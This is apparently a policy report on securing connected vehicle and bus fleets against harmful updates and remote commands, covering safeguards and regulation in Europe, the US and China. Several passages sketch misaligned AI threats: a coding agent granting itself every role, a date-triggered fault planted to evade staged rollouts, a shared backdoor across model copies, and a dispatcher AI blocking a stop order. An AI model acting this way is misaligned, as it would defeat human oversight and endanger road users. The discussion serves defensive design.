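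Delaying an update gives the operator time but may not show what the update does. Because manufacturers encrypt their updates, the operator can tell only when an update arrives, how large it is and where it came from. To learn more, the operator could install the update on one bus and drive it for a few days before updating the rest. This would catch an update that disables buses immediately, but not one set to act on a later date. It would also delay security fixes, so the operator needs a quick way to let urgent ones through.

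#### Taking out the SIM card

Removing the SIM card, a seemingly simpler measure, may not fully disconnect a vehicle. Breivik and Tjomsland note that a vehicle may also have Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a satellite link, and that its maker could hide an eSIM, which does the same job as a SIM card, inside a chip. The trade site Bus-News reported that removing the card would cut the Yutong bus's connection immediately, but the testers did not demonstrate this. They only proposed isolating the communications module that holds the card.

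Some of those connections matter more than others. Ruter earlier said that the cameras on its buses had no internet connection. It now says that they send images over the internet, only to the operators, through a system fitted later. The camera link cannot affect the brakes if it has no route to them. An operator therefore has to identify every connection and what it can reach, rather than count SIM cards.

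If the connection is cut, the operator loses live data on the bus's position and condition, which it uses to plan repairs and run passenger apps. Mechanics have to install software fixes by hand, and drivers can't warm up the bus remotely. In a private car, losing the mobile connection may disable automatic emergency calls after a crash.

Some fleets operate without remote updates. RSIS (2026) reports that Singapore's 20 Yutong buses have no over-the-air capability and, according to the country's transport authority, have worked as intended since 2020. Workshop updates limit harm because a malicious version can spread only as fast as mechanics install it, but they don't make the software itself safer. A fleet of 20 buses is much easier to update by hand than a million private cars.

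### Who can release software

Uptane relies on offline signing keys, but these don't help if the people who hold them unknowingly sign a harmful update. The manufacturer therefore also has to ensure that no single person or AI can both write and release software.

A coding agent could have permission to propose a change but not to accept it. A reviewer with a different login would approve the change, a separate system would build the software from approved code only, and several people would sign the result with keys that no AI can reach. Somebody else would have to manage the permissions, because an AI that ran the company's login system could give itself every role.

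Adding reviewers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss a harmful change 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of cases. If the second always misses what the first misses, the figure stays at 20 per cent. Two copies of the same AI model are likely to be closer to the second case, and a backdoor planted in one would be in both. A human reviewer who accepts the AI's summary without reading the code also adds little.

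A bus could also require two signatures on every update, one from the manufacturer and one from the operator. A foreign government that put pressure on the manufacturer would then be unable to change the software on Oslo's buses without the operator's signature. However, the operator would need enough expertise to judge an update, and could delay an urgent repair. Private owners don't have that expertise, so an independent body would have to sign for them.

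The same principle applies to remote commands. At the Texas dealership, the culprit disabled more than 100 cars using one password that belonged to another person. If a second employee had needed to approve each command, the culprit would have needed either two people's logins or an employee who approved the commands without checking them.

Divided approval takes time, so a company may create an emergency procedure that skips some of the steps. An attacker will prefer that route. One safeguard is to limit the emergency procedure to withdrawing software or blocking traffic, and to require the full set of approvals for anything new.

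#### Limits on commands per hour

A limit on commands works best when it applies to each login and each type of command. If the owners of one million cars each send an average of two commands a day, the fleet receives about 83,000 an hour. A fleet-wide limit of twice that average would let an intruder send another 83,000 an hour, enough to reach every car in 12 hours. An intruder using an employee's login limited to 20 cars an hour would need 50,000 hours, or more than five years, to reach them all.

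Dangerous commands can have much lower limits because people rarely need them. A manufacturer might allow only ten commands an hour that slow a car in motion, which would hardly affect the police. The researchers who got into Kia's dealer website could in theory have taken over 2,880 cars a day, one at a time. A dealership has no reason to hand over that many cars, so a daily limit per dealer would have stopped such an attack early.

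An intruder who controls the server that counts the commands can raise the limit, so the count belongs on a separate system with its own logins. An attacker might also use up the allowance to block genuine requests, which would be a nuisance for unlocking but could be serious for a command that the police need.

### Releasing updates in stages

In a staged release, a manufacturer sends new software to a small part of the fleet and waits before sending it to the rest. If the manufacturer finds a fault after updating 1 per cent of a fleet of one million cars and stops the release, the fault reaches only 10,000 cars.

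Whether the company finds the fault in time depends on how often it shows. The table compares a common fault with a rare one.

| Share of the fleet updated | Cars with the new software | Failures per day if 1 car in 1,000 fails daily | Failures per day if 1 car in 1 million fails daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The common fault would cause ten failures on the first day. The rare fault would take 100 days on average to appear at the 1 per cent stage, and few companies would wait that long.

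Even if the first stage of a rollout produces no failures, the full fleet could still have many. Suppose the company watches 10,000 cars for three days, or 30,000 car-days, and sees no failures. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95 per cent confident that the daily failure rate per car is below 3 ÷ 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. A rate just under that limit would mean about 100 failures a day in a fleet of one million.

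Staged rollouts are good at catching faults that appear quickly, such as the one in the October 2025 Jeep update, which caused some vehicles to lose power within days. A stage containing one per cent of the 24,238 recalled vehicles would have included about 242. But NHTSA received only about 200 complaints about the whole group in four days, so 242 vehicles might have produced just two. A company that relied on complaints could easily have gone on to the next stage. It would do better to have the vehicles report power losses and unexpected resets automatically.

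Waymo's school bus fault would have been much harder to catch, because it appeared only when a car encountered a stopped school bus. The company knew of 12 traffic citations among 3,067 affected cars. At the same rate, the 31 cars in a 1 per cent rollout stage would have received 0.12 citations over the same period, so most likely none. For faults like this, the first cars should include some that drive in the conditions most likely to reveal a problem, and simulation has to cover the conditions those cars don't encounter.

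A planted fault can defeat a staged rollout. If an attacker or a misaligned AI writes software that behaves normally until a date after the rollout ends, no stage will reveal the fault, and all one million cars will have it when the date arrives. Longer stages help only if the date falls within them. Keeping part of the fleet on an older version would leave some vehicles working, but they would lack the latest security fixes.

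Every staged release involves a version of that trade-off. If a manufacturer takes two weeks to get beyond the first 1 per cent, the other 990,000 cars keep the old flaw for that long. Because a server normally decides which cars belong to each stage, an intruder in that server may be able to skip the stages. Requiring fresh approval from the holders of offline keys before each stage would prevent this, as long as the cars check for that approval.

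### Dividing the fleet

Separate servers and keys for different parts of a fleet limit how many vehicles one break-in can reach. If a manufacturer divides one million cars into 20 equal groups, an intruder in one group's back end can command 50,000 of them. Each group needs its own signing keys, administrators and login system, because an intruder with an administrator password that works for all 20 groups can still command the whole fleet.

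Splitting a fleet among separate back ends doesn't reduce the average number of cars exposed. Suppose each back end has a 1 per cent chance of a serious break-in each year. A single back end controlling one million cars would expose an average of 10,000 cars a year (1 per cent × 1,000,000). Twenty independent back ends controlling 50,000 cars each would expose the same average number (20 × 1 per cent × 50,000). The chance of at least one break-in would rise from 1 per cent to about 18 per cent, because there are more back ends to attack.

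Dividing a fleet into groups with separate control systems makes losing all the cars at once almost impossible, if the systems really are independent. This benefit outweighs the drawbacks because harm can grow faster than the number of vehicles affected. In the Manhattan traffic model, for instance, a city goes from slow to impassable as the number of stopped cars rises through a fairly narrow range. For the same reason, each group should be spread across many cities. If a manufacturer divided its fleet by region, one break-in could still stop most of its cars in a single city.

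Vehicles also have to be isolated from one another. NHTSA recommends that a credential taken from one vehicle not give access to any other. Otherwise an attacker could buy one car, take it apart and use its credential to get into the rest.

A bus company can divide its fleet by buying from several manufacturers. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*, 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses, about 22 per cent, were made in China. If all of those stopped, 1,096 would remain. Norway's fleet as a whole may become less evenly divided. Solberg (2026), in *Regjeringen vurderer maksgrense for kinesiske busser*, reports that by 2033 about 60 per cent of the country's buses could come from countries with which it has no security cooperation, and that the government is considering a cap on Chinese buses.

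Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026) quotes Norway's transport minister, Jon-Ivar Nygård, on the need to avoid relying too heavily on one supplier or country. His ministry has proposed letting public buyers depart from the zero-emission requirement when necessary for security. Diversifying the fleet could therefore mean buying more diesel buses.

#### When suppliers are shared

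Buses from different brands may contain the same parts or depend on the same service. Solberg (2026), in *Avviser at europeiske busser er sterkt avhengige av kinesiske komponenter*, reports that Volvo's Norwegian bus business calls the Chinese content of its buses low but leaves the batteries out of its calculation. The security risk from a battery depends on whether its control unit accepts commands or updates from outside, and the origin of the parts doesn't settle that.

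Shared software services, such as the update platform in which Ruter found vulnerabilities, are a more direct problem. Suppose the 20 groups in the example all use one such platform, and a break-in there has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of reaching every group. The yearly chance of losing the whole fleet, which was the manufacturer's main worry, then falls only from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, even though the manufacturer has paid for 20 back ends.

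An AI model can also be a shared supplier. If several carmakers used the same model to write code or manage servers, a hidden fault in it could affect all their fleets, even if the companies had no other connection.

### The central stop control

When other barriers fail, the manufacturer or operator may still be able to limit the harm by centrally blocking commands and updates to the vehicles. These are the safest things to stop centrally, because the vehicles can keep driving. Sprint did this in 2015 when it blocked the network traffic that an attack on Jeeps relied on. NHTSA now advises manufacturers to prepare to make similar changes to network rules quickly, for one vehicle, a group or all of them.

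Stopping the vehicles themselves is riskier. Waymo's order to pull over in December 2025 was useful because its cars were already getting stuck. But an attacker who could send a fleet-wide order to stop would not need to find a flaw in the cars, and a false alarm could do the same damage. If the cars stopped in their lanes, the result could resemble the failure in Wuhan, on a larger scale.

A good stop control has few powers. It might be able to tell driverless cars to finish crossing a junction, find a safe place and park, but not to brake hard or change their route. It should have its own keys and logins that no AI dispatching the cars can use, because a misaligned dispatcher might otherwise block the order to stop. The operator can also stop one group of cars at a time, unless the danger is too urgent for that.

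There is no ideal number of people to require for an order to isolate a fleet. One person can give the order in seconds, but can also misuse that power just as quickly. Requiring three people to agree makes misuse harder, but the cars may keep driving dangerously while someone tries to reach the third. A reasonable compromise is to let one person freeze commands and updates, require two to park the cars, and require more than two to put them back on the road.

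The stop order also has to reach the cars. An operator could design them to park whenever they lose contact. An attacker then couldn't keep them driving by jamming the order, but every network failure would stop part of the fleet. For cars that can drive safely by themselves, it is usually better to finish the trip and then wait for the connection to return.

Drivers can already stop most human-driven cars safely, so for a private fleet, a central freeze on commands and updates offers most of the benefit of isolation. A command that stops a million moving cars would create a greater danger than most of those it could prevent.

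The table below rates the public evidence for each measure. A measure rated "weak" has had little public testing but may still work well.

| Measure | Failure it limits | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway with a list of permitted messages | Intrusion through the modem, radio or other connected parts | Each new feature may need a new rule | Moderate: separation protected some cars that shared the Jeep's radio supplier, but researchers have broken into Tesla gateways |
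| On-board refusal while moving | Unsafe remote commands | Conflicts with services such as slowing a stolen car | Moderate: it limited the 2015 Jeep attack, but researchers later got past it by cable |
| Independent safety controller | Dangerous decisions by driving software | Extra hardware; needless braking | Weak: mostly engineering argument |
| Brakes and stop controls that need no network | Loss of software, power or connection in a moving vehicle | Extra parts; no help if the vehicle won't start | Strong for ordinary failures, weaker for hostile software |
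| Operator's firewall and delayed updates | Sudden action by a manufacturer or an intruder in its servers | Skilled staff; slower security fixes | Weak: Ruter can delay signals but has published no test against an attack |
| SIM removal | Commands and updates over the mobile network | Loss of live data, remote repairs and other services | Weak: not demonstrated in the Norwegian test |
| Offline signing keys | Theft of keys from a server | Slower releases | Moderate: well-studied designs, little evidence from attacks on vehicles |
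| Divided approval | One person or AI releasing harmful software | Slower releases; more staff | Weak: depends on reviewers making different mistakes |
| Limits on commands per hour | Mass misuse of a valid login | Occasional delays to genuine requests | Weak: clear arithmetic, no published test |
| Staged release | Common faults that appear soon after an update | Slower security fixes | Moderate for immediate faults, weak for rare or delayed ones |
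| Separate back ends and keys | One break-in reaching the whole fleet | Duplicate systems and staff | Weak: traffic models and arithmetic; shared suppliers can undo it |
| Central freeze on commands and updates | Attacks or faulty releases still in progress | Interrupted services | Moderate: a similar block closed the Jeep's long-range route within days |
| Central order to park | Dangerous behaviour by driverless cars | Blocked roads; open to misuse | Moderate: Waymo has used it, but it did not clear the streets quickly |

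## What do vehicle regulations require, and what do they leave uncovered?

In the EU, Britain and Japan, a manufacturer must show an official authority that it manages cybersecurity and software updates properly before it can sell a new model. The United States requires no such approval but bans some Chinese and Russian technology from new cars. China has its own mandatory standards and makes manufacturers register their updates. Under nearly all of these rules, manufacturers check the content of their own updates. None of the rules specifically covers an AI that writes a manufacturer's software or runs its servers.

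### Approving the company, then the vehicle

Type approval is official confirmation that a vehicle model meets the rules. Many countries require it before a manufacturer can sell the model. UN Regulation No. 155 extends type approval to cybersecurity, and No. 156 extends it to software updates. Under both, an approval authority first assesses the manufacturer's management system, meaning its procedures and who is responsible for them, and then assesses the vehicle model.

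Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a new electric van in the EU. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes these regulations, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets out the main steps:

1. The manufacturer describes how it finds and ranks risks, tests vehicles, manages suppliers and responds to attacks. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.
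2. The manufacturer identifies the van's critical parts and assesses the risks to them. It has to consider every threat on a list in the regulation, along with any others that are relevant.
3. The authority checks the records of those risks, the protective measures and the test results.
4. The authority tests a van to confirm that the measures exist. It tests only a sample of them, mainly those for the highest risks, and may work with the manufacturer.
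5. The authority approves the model. Under EU law, approval in one member state is valid in all of them.
6. The manufacturer monitors the vans it has sold and reports to the authority at least once a year. If the reports or the response to problems are inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate.

This process resembles a financial audit more than a crash test. The British authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, assesses a company's management systems and interviews the people involved, according to its *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The Dutch authority, RDW, similarly says in *Software updates* that the manufacturer is responsible for cybersecurity and that RDW checks that it takes that responsibility.

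An audit suits a field in which attacks change faster than laws. It also obliges manufacturers to look for well-known mistakes, such as the unprotected gateways and unnecessary open internet ports on the regulation's list of threats. The 2014 Jeep had an open port of this kind.

The duties continue until the last vehicle of that model is off the road, but the regulation requires only that manufacturers deal with threats within a "reasonable timeframe". An authority would have to decide whether nine weeks, the time Kia took in the United States, was reasonable. The main penalty is the loss of the certificate or the approval, which is a serious threat to a company that still wants to sell cars but does nothing to deter one that has gone bankrupt and left its customers without updates.

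#### Insiders, altered software and AI

Several of the listed threats match ways an insider could misuse a fleet. They include staff who abuse their access to the back end, stolen signing keys, and short encryption keys that stay in use too long.

The list also includes software that someone alters before the update process begins, which code signing cannot catch. The regulation's listed remedy is secure update procedures, but these would deliver the altered software as reliably as the original. Manufacturers must find another remedy when the listed one is not enough, so a strict authority could insist on independent code review, though the regulation doesn't require it to.

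The list does not mention AI. Its entry on insiders refers to abuse "by staff", and an AI agent with its own login is not staff. However, the regulation defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may lead to harm, and this definition does not require an attacker. An authority could therefore ask a manufacturer how it limits its coding agents, including any that are misaligned, but it would have no agreed minimum to compare the answer with.

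#### The ISO standards

The regulations set out what a manufacturer must achieve, and two voluntary engineering standards give more detail on how to achieve it. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering, and the Vehicle Certification Agency says the requirements of Regulation No. 155 map closely onto it. ISO 24089, which covers software update engineering, is the closest standard to Regulation No. 156.

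ISO/SAE 21434 is especially useful for dealing with suppliers. Only vehicle manufacturers can get approval under Regulation No. 155, so a company that makes brake units, for example, has no certificate of its own. The manufacturer has to pass its security requirements on to the supplier through contracts, and the standard has a clause on how the two companies should divide the work. Following the standards doesn't guarantee approval. The regulation mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know.

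### Who decides whether an update needs approval?

Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates and to renew the certification at least every three years. It applies to workshop updates as well as wireless ones, according to *UNECE R156*, a glossary by the software company itemis. Yutong's switch to workshop updates in Britain would not by itself exempt its buses from such a rule.

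UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the manufacturer to record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether any of those systems have type approval, and whether the manufacturer asked an authority to approve the change. The manufacturer must also confirm that the update will install safely and securely and has passed its tests.

Manufacturers track versions with an identification number for the software in each approved system. They must be able to show which versions each number refers to, and they assess whether each update affects the existing approval.

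Suppose the van's manufacturer changes how hard the brakes respond to the pedal. Braking is an approved feature, so the manufacturer has to involve the authority. If it changes the modem's software instead, it may conclude that no approved feature is affected and release the update without involving the authority.

The Jeep update of October 2025, in which a telematics fault cut drive power, shows how that judgement can go wrong. The recalled vehicles were in the United States, where Regulation No. 156 does not apply, but a European manufacturer could make the same mistake in good faith. A manufacturer that wanted to hide a harmful change would have even less reason to say it affected the brakes.

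Even when an authority reviews an update, it mainly checks whether the vehicle still meets the approval requirements. Finding a hidden function set to activate at a later date would require a different kind of examination.

### Which vehicles do the UN rules cover?

In the EU, Regulation No. 155 has applied to new models of cars, vans, trucks and buses since July 2022, and since July 2024 it has also applied to models approved earlier. The current text also covers motorcycles, with a longer transition. Regulation No. 156 took effect in stages and was extended to a further group of newly built vehicles in July 2026. In Great Britain, Regulation No. 155 has applied to new models since 1 June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security company VicOne.

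Both regulations therefore leave out many of the vehicles on the road. Cars sold in 2020, like the Nissan Leaf that researchers steered over the internet, did not need this approval and will be in use for years.

The regulations fall under a 1958 UN agreement. It has 54 members, including the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea, according to Thales' *Driving cybersecurity*. Members can choose which regulations to apply. The United States and China, two of the world's largest car markets, are not members, so they have separate rules.

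In April 2026, a UN working group discussed amendments to the UN rules on the remote operation of automated driving systems and on the authorities' responsibility for management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The EU already has its own rules for approving driverless vehicles, which cover testing, cybersecurity, data recording and incident reports.

### The EU's 2026 risk assessment

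The NIS Cooperation Group produced its assessment of connected vehicles with the European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. National experts identified 107 risks and rated each for impact and likelihood. The group selected the 14 risks rated "critical" for impact and "medium" for likelihood, the highest combination any risk received. The ratings are expert judgements, so they are useful for ranking risks but not for estimating how often an attack will happen.

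The table below shows where the 14 risks fall and what the group concluded about existing rules. "Yes" assumes that companies and authorities implement the rules properly.

| Area | Top risks | Do existing rules address them? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | 3 | Yes for two, but not for a hostile state interfering with training |
| Vehicle control, including brakes and batteries | 3 | Yes |
| Communications | 1 | Yes |
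| Sensors | 2 | Yes |
| Back end and updates | 2 | Yes, except when the manufacturer's own update is malicious |
| Manufacturers and suppliers under pressure from a hostile state | 2 | No |
| Charging equipment | 1 | A separate EU law applies, but security is poor |

While a vehicle is charging, an attacker could overcharge its battery until it catches fire or explodes. The group cites a study of 235 public fast-charging systems in four European countries, which found that only 12 per cent used a standard form of encryption. Type approval for the vehicle does not fix security weaknesses in the charger.

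The assessment focuses on malicious acts because most of the threats the experts named were malicious. It therefore barely covers misaligned AI or ordinary software errors.

#### The gap in checking updates

EU rules require manufacturers to deliver updates securely, with measures such as code signing and version control. Experts told the group that manufacturers verify the content of updates themselves, and the group concluded that existing measures do not adequately cover intentionally malicious updates.

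Elsewhere, the assessment includes attacks on over-the-air updates among the risks that type approval does address. This is compatible with the warning about malicious updates if "attacks" means outsiders tampering with an update, and the warning is about updates from the manufacturer or someone with authority inside it.

The group argues that type approval is a poor defence against a hostile state because legislators designed it mainly for traffic safety, and the organisations that carry it out lack the resources to deal with organised, possibly government-backed attacks. The group considers forced sabotage by a supplier "not highly likely" but potentially devastating.

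The assessment slightly overstates its evidence on manufacturers' access. It says that a European bus operator found an undisclosed function for stopping a bus remotely, but the operator, Ruter, had only inferred from Yutong's access that this was possible in theory.

#### What the group recommends

The assessment makes 16 recommendations: eight for the Commission, four for member states, three for vehicle manufacturers and one for charging operators. The main one is for the Commission to work with member states to reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for driving software, communications and control systems that can receive remote updates. The assessment also recommends that member states have laws or policies that let them restrict or exclude such suppliers, and that they encourage buyers to use several vendors. It recommends that manufacturers strengthen the security of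 their cloud systems.

None of the 16 explicitly calls for an independent check of what updates contain. The group identified a gap that exists at every manufacturer, but the group's main remedy applies only to manufacturers and suppliers that a hostile state might control. This may be because excluding a supplier is easier than examining millions of lines of code for each update.

The assessment is advisory and does not change anyone's legal duties. It uses "high-risk supplier" as a working term, so its publication did not give any company that status.

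#### What the EU has done since

The European Commission published the assessment on 13 February 2026 together with a toolbox of recommended measures for securing supply chains (*Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security*, 2026). The toolbox is also non-binding.

A binding law may follow. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act, which would let it designate countries as cybersecurity concerns and classify suppliers those countries control as high-risk. According to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026), those suppliers would lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public contracts, and organisations in critical sectors might have to remove equipment they had bought legally. These rules could affect a public bus operator far more directly than a private motorist.

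Member states broadly support a stronger EU cybersecurity agency but disagree about excluding high-risk suppliers. The exclusion mechanism was still the most controversial part of the proposal when ministers debated it in June, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. Several governments doubt that the EU has the power to adopt it, because national security is a matter for each state. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice supported that view of national security in a separate case, but the court had not yet ruled in July.

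The law was still under negotiation in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *French Lawmakers Urge EU to Restrict BYD Imports Over Security Concerns* (2026). That month, 14 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to have ENISA assess cars from the Chinese manufacturer BYD and consider listing the company as high-risk. BYD replied that nobody can access its European data from China, according to AsiaOne's *EU lawmakers push for bloc to assess security threat from BYD cars* (2026). This addresses spying more than physical harm, because a manufacturer could store all its data in Europe and still send a harmful update from elsewhere.

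The same report shows why a vehicle's place of manufacture is a poor guide to who controls it. In September the Commission proposed rules that could favour European content in public tenders, but BYD could still compete because it has a factory in Hungary.

### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Most of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to AI in type-approved vehicles, but it amends vehicle law so that type-approval rules for AI safety components must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Those requirements include good training data, risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A driving model would very probably count as a safety component, so officials could eventually scrutinize how manufacturers train one.

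The NIS Cooperation Group gave 2 August 2027 as the planned date for fully implementing the rules on AI in vehicles. That date was already uncertain because the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI.

A coding agent at the manufacturer would not normally be a safety component, because it never runs in the car. The Act places separate duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, but those duties don't determine whether a carmaker may let such a model approve updates.

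The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, but it excludes vehicles that come under the EU's General Safety Regulation, on the grounds that Regulation No. 155 covers them. The Act does apply to components sold separately, except spare parts. An anti-theft device like the one Californian dealers fitted could therefore fall under the Act if a company sold it in Europe.

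The EU Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027 (Automotive IQ, *EU Cyber Resilience Act Explained for Automotive*).

The NIS2 Directive may be the EU law that comes closest to covering an AI agent on a carmaker's servers. It requires companies in critical sectors, including vehicle manufacturing, to manage cybersecurity risks in their own operations. A careful company would include its AI agents in that work, as it would its employees and contractors.

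### The American ban on Chinese and Russian technology

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its connected vehicle rule in January 2025. The bureau was mainly concerned that Chinese or Russian companies might have to share data or allow remote access to vehicles in the United States, according to BIS's *Connected Vehicles*.

The rule covers two kinds of software: software that connects a vehicle to the outside world and software for automated driving. It also covers connectivity hardware, such as the parts of a telematics unit. The bans start at different times:

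| What the rule bans | When the ban starts |
|---|---|
| Connectivity and automated driving software with Chinese or Russian links | Model year 2027 |
| Sales of new connected vehicles with this technology by manufacturers with such links, even if they build the vehicles in the United States | Model year 2027 |
| Connectivity hardware with such links | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

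Technology counts as linked to China or Russia if the company that designed, developed, made or supplied it is owned or controlled by either country, or subject to its jurisdiction or direction. The bans on selling vehicles apply to manufacturers that act "knowingly", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Import Ban on Connected Vehicles with Chinese or Russian Components*. Certain manufacturers and importers must declare their compliance every year.

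The rule has several exemptions. BIS can authorise particular transactions or whole categories of them. Most open-source software is exempt, although the EU assessment lists a backdoor in a widely used open-source library among its top risks. According to *Biden Administration Bans “Nearly All” Chinese Vehicles*, from the American manufacturers' association NAM, the rule also exempts technology developed before 17 March 2026 unless it is substantially modified later. This spares companies from replacing working software, but it may also make them reluctant to change old code that needs a major security fix.

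The rule applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it does not cover city buses or heavy trucks. The government said in early 2025 that it would write a separate rule for those vehicles "in the near future", according to Trucking Dive. An ordinary brake control unit from a Chinese supplier also appears to fall outside the rule, because it handles neither connectivity nor automated driving.

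The software ban took effect on 17 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026). The hardware ban is still to come. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) reports that proposed legislation would also add ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers headquartered outside China.

### Software recalls in the United States

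American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves a model before sale. NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. The agency's strongest power applies once a vehicle is found to have a safety defect. The manufacturer must report the defect within five working days of identifying it and repair the vehicles free of charge. A wireless update can count as the repair, but it is still legally a recall.

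This gives the public a record that an unreported software fix would not. Much of what is known about the Jeep update and Waymo's school bus fault comes from recall reports. The record also gives NHTSA a reason to follow up, as the agency did when Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after their update.

But a recall begins after something has gone wrong, and the manufacturer can file the paperwork after the repair. Waymo, for example, filed its school bus report more than three weeks after it had finished updating the affected cars. This order does little harm when a defect appears gradually, but if a malicious update affected every car on the same morning, a recall would mainly help to explain the damage and organise the repair.

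### China's rules

China has two mandatory national standards that resemble the UN regulations, GB 44495-2024 for vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496-2024 for software updates. Both took effect for new models on 1 January 2026, with a later deadline for existing models. The cybersecurity standard specifies detailed technical requirements and tests for the vehicle, whereas Regulation No. 155 leaves more of this to the manufacturer and the approval authority.

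Since 2022, manufacturers in China have also had to file over-the-air updates with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They can proceed after filing if the update does not affect features such as safety or theft protection, but must submit test evidence if it does. The ministry must approve in advance any update that changes automated driving at level 3 or above, where the car drives itself in some conditions without constant human supervision.

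In 2025 the ministry and China's market regulator tightened their supervision of software updates and warned companies not to use them to conceal defects. A manufacturer might otherwise fix a dangerous fault through an update without disclosing it.

China therefore comes closest to official control over individual updates. But its system checks documents and test results, so it could miss a well-hidden backdoor. It also does little to reassure a foreign buyer worried about pressure from the Chinese government, since that government grants the approval.

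### Four questions about an update

The table below compares the rules on the questions that matter most if an intruder, an employee or an AI tries to send something harmful to a fleet.

| Rules | Who may send an update? | Who checks its content? | Who can stop it? | Do they cover AI inside the manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations No. 155 and No. 156 | A manufacturer with a certified update process | The manufacturer; an authority reviews changes to approved features | The authority can withdraw certificates and approvals | Not specifically, though they cover abuse by staff |
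| US connected vehicle rule | Restrictions depend on who made the software, not on who sends it | Nobody, under this rule | The Commerce Department can enforce the ban on sales | No |
| US recall law | Any manufacturer | The manufacturer | NHTSA can order a recall after finding a defect | No |
| Chinese rules | A manufacturer that has filed the update | The manufacturer; the ministry approves some changes to automated driving | Regulators can order a recall | Not specifically |

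No authority in the table has the technical means to halt an update already on its way to vehicles. EU law also lets national authorities order a recall when vehicles pose a serious risk, but that takes time too. Only the manufacturer's staff can stop a bad release within minutes. In the Jeep case, officials first contacted the company four days after the release.

An AI with permission to release software could therefore meet the paperwork requirements of all four sets of rules. The manufacturer would hold the necessary certificate, the software might have no foreign links, and the AI could fill in the required records itself. Detecting a harmful change would depend on the manufacturer's own reviewers.

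### Are supplier bans the right answer?

The case for bans is that some threats are too hard to inspect for. A manufacturer with legitimate access can send a harmful update at any time, so a bus that passes every test in January may be dangerous in June. The NIS Cooperation Group accepts that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation keeps most manufacturers honest, but considers this inadequate when a government or military can coerce the company. The remote locking of stolen Ukrainian harvesters in 2022 showed that whoever holds such access may use it during a war. If a buyer can't verify the software or rely on commercial incentives, choosing a different supplier may be the most practical defence left.

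The objection to bans is that they would have prevented almost none of the fleet-wide failures on record. The Texas dealership case, the faulty Jeep update and the Waymo stoppages in San Francisco all had domestic causes, and Baidu's taxis failed in China. No published account traces the server flaws at Kia, Subaru and other carmakers to a Chinese supplier.

Bans may still be justified despite this record, because a government would probably save sabotage for a crisis. The record shows that bans and ordinary safeguards deal with different risks. A ban on new purchases would also take years to work, because buses already under contract would stay on the road unless the authorities paid to replace them.

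Components make it even harder to decide what a ban should cover. The NIS Cooperation Group warns that a supplier's part can provide a route into a vehicle even if the vehicle's manufacturer is trustworthy. Enforcing a strict ban would mean tracing every control unit and software library to its origin, but a looser ban would give buyers confidence in a European bus even if its battery controller accepted updates from the companies the ban was meant to exclude.

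A manufacturer's nationality matters little to the risk from AI used inside the company, because an American or German carmaker would pass any ownership test even if its coding agent were misaligned. Independent checks of what software updates do could catch some harmful changes from both foreign and domestic manufacturers, but they would require far more technical staff than approval authorities have today.
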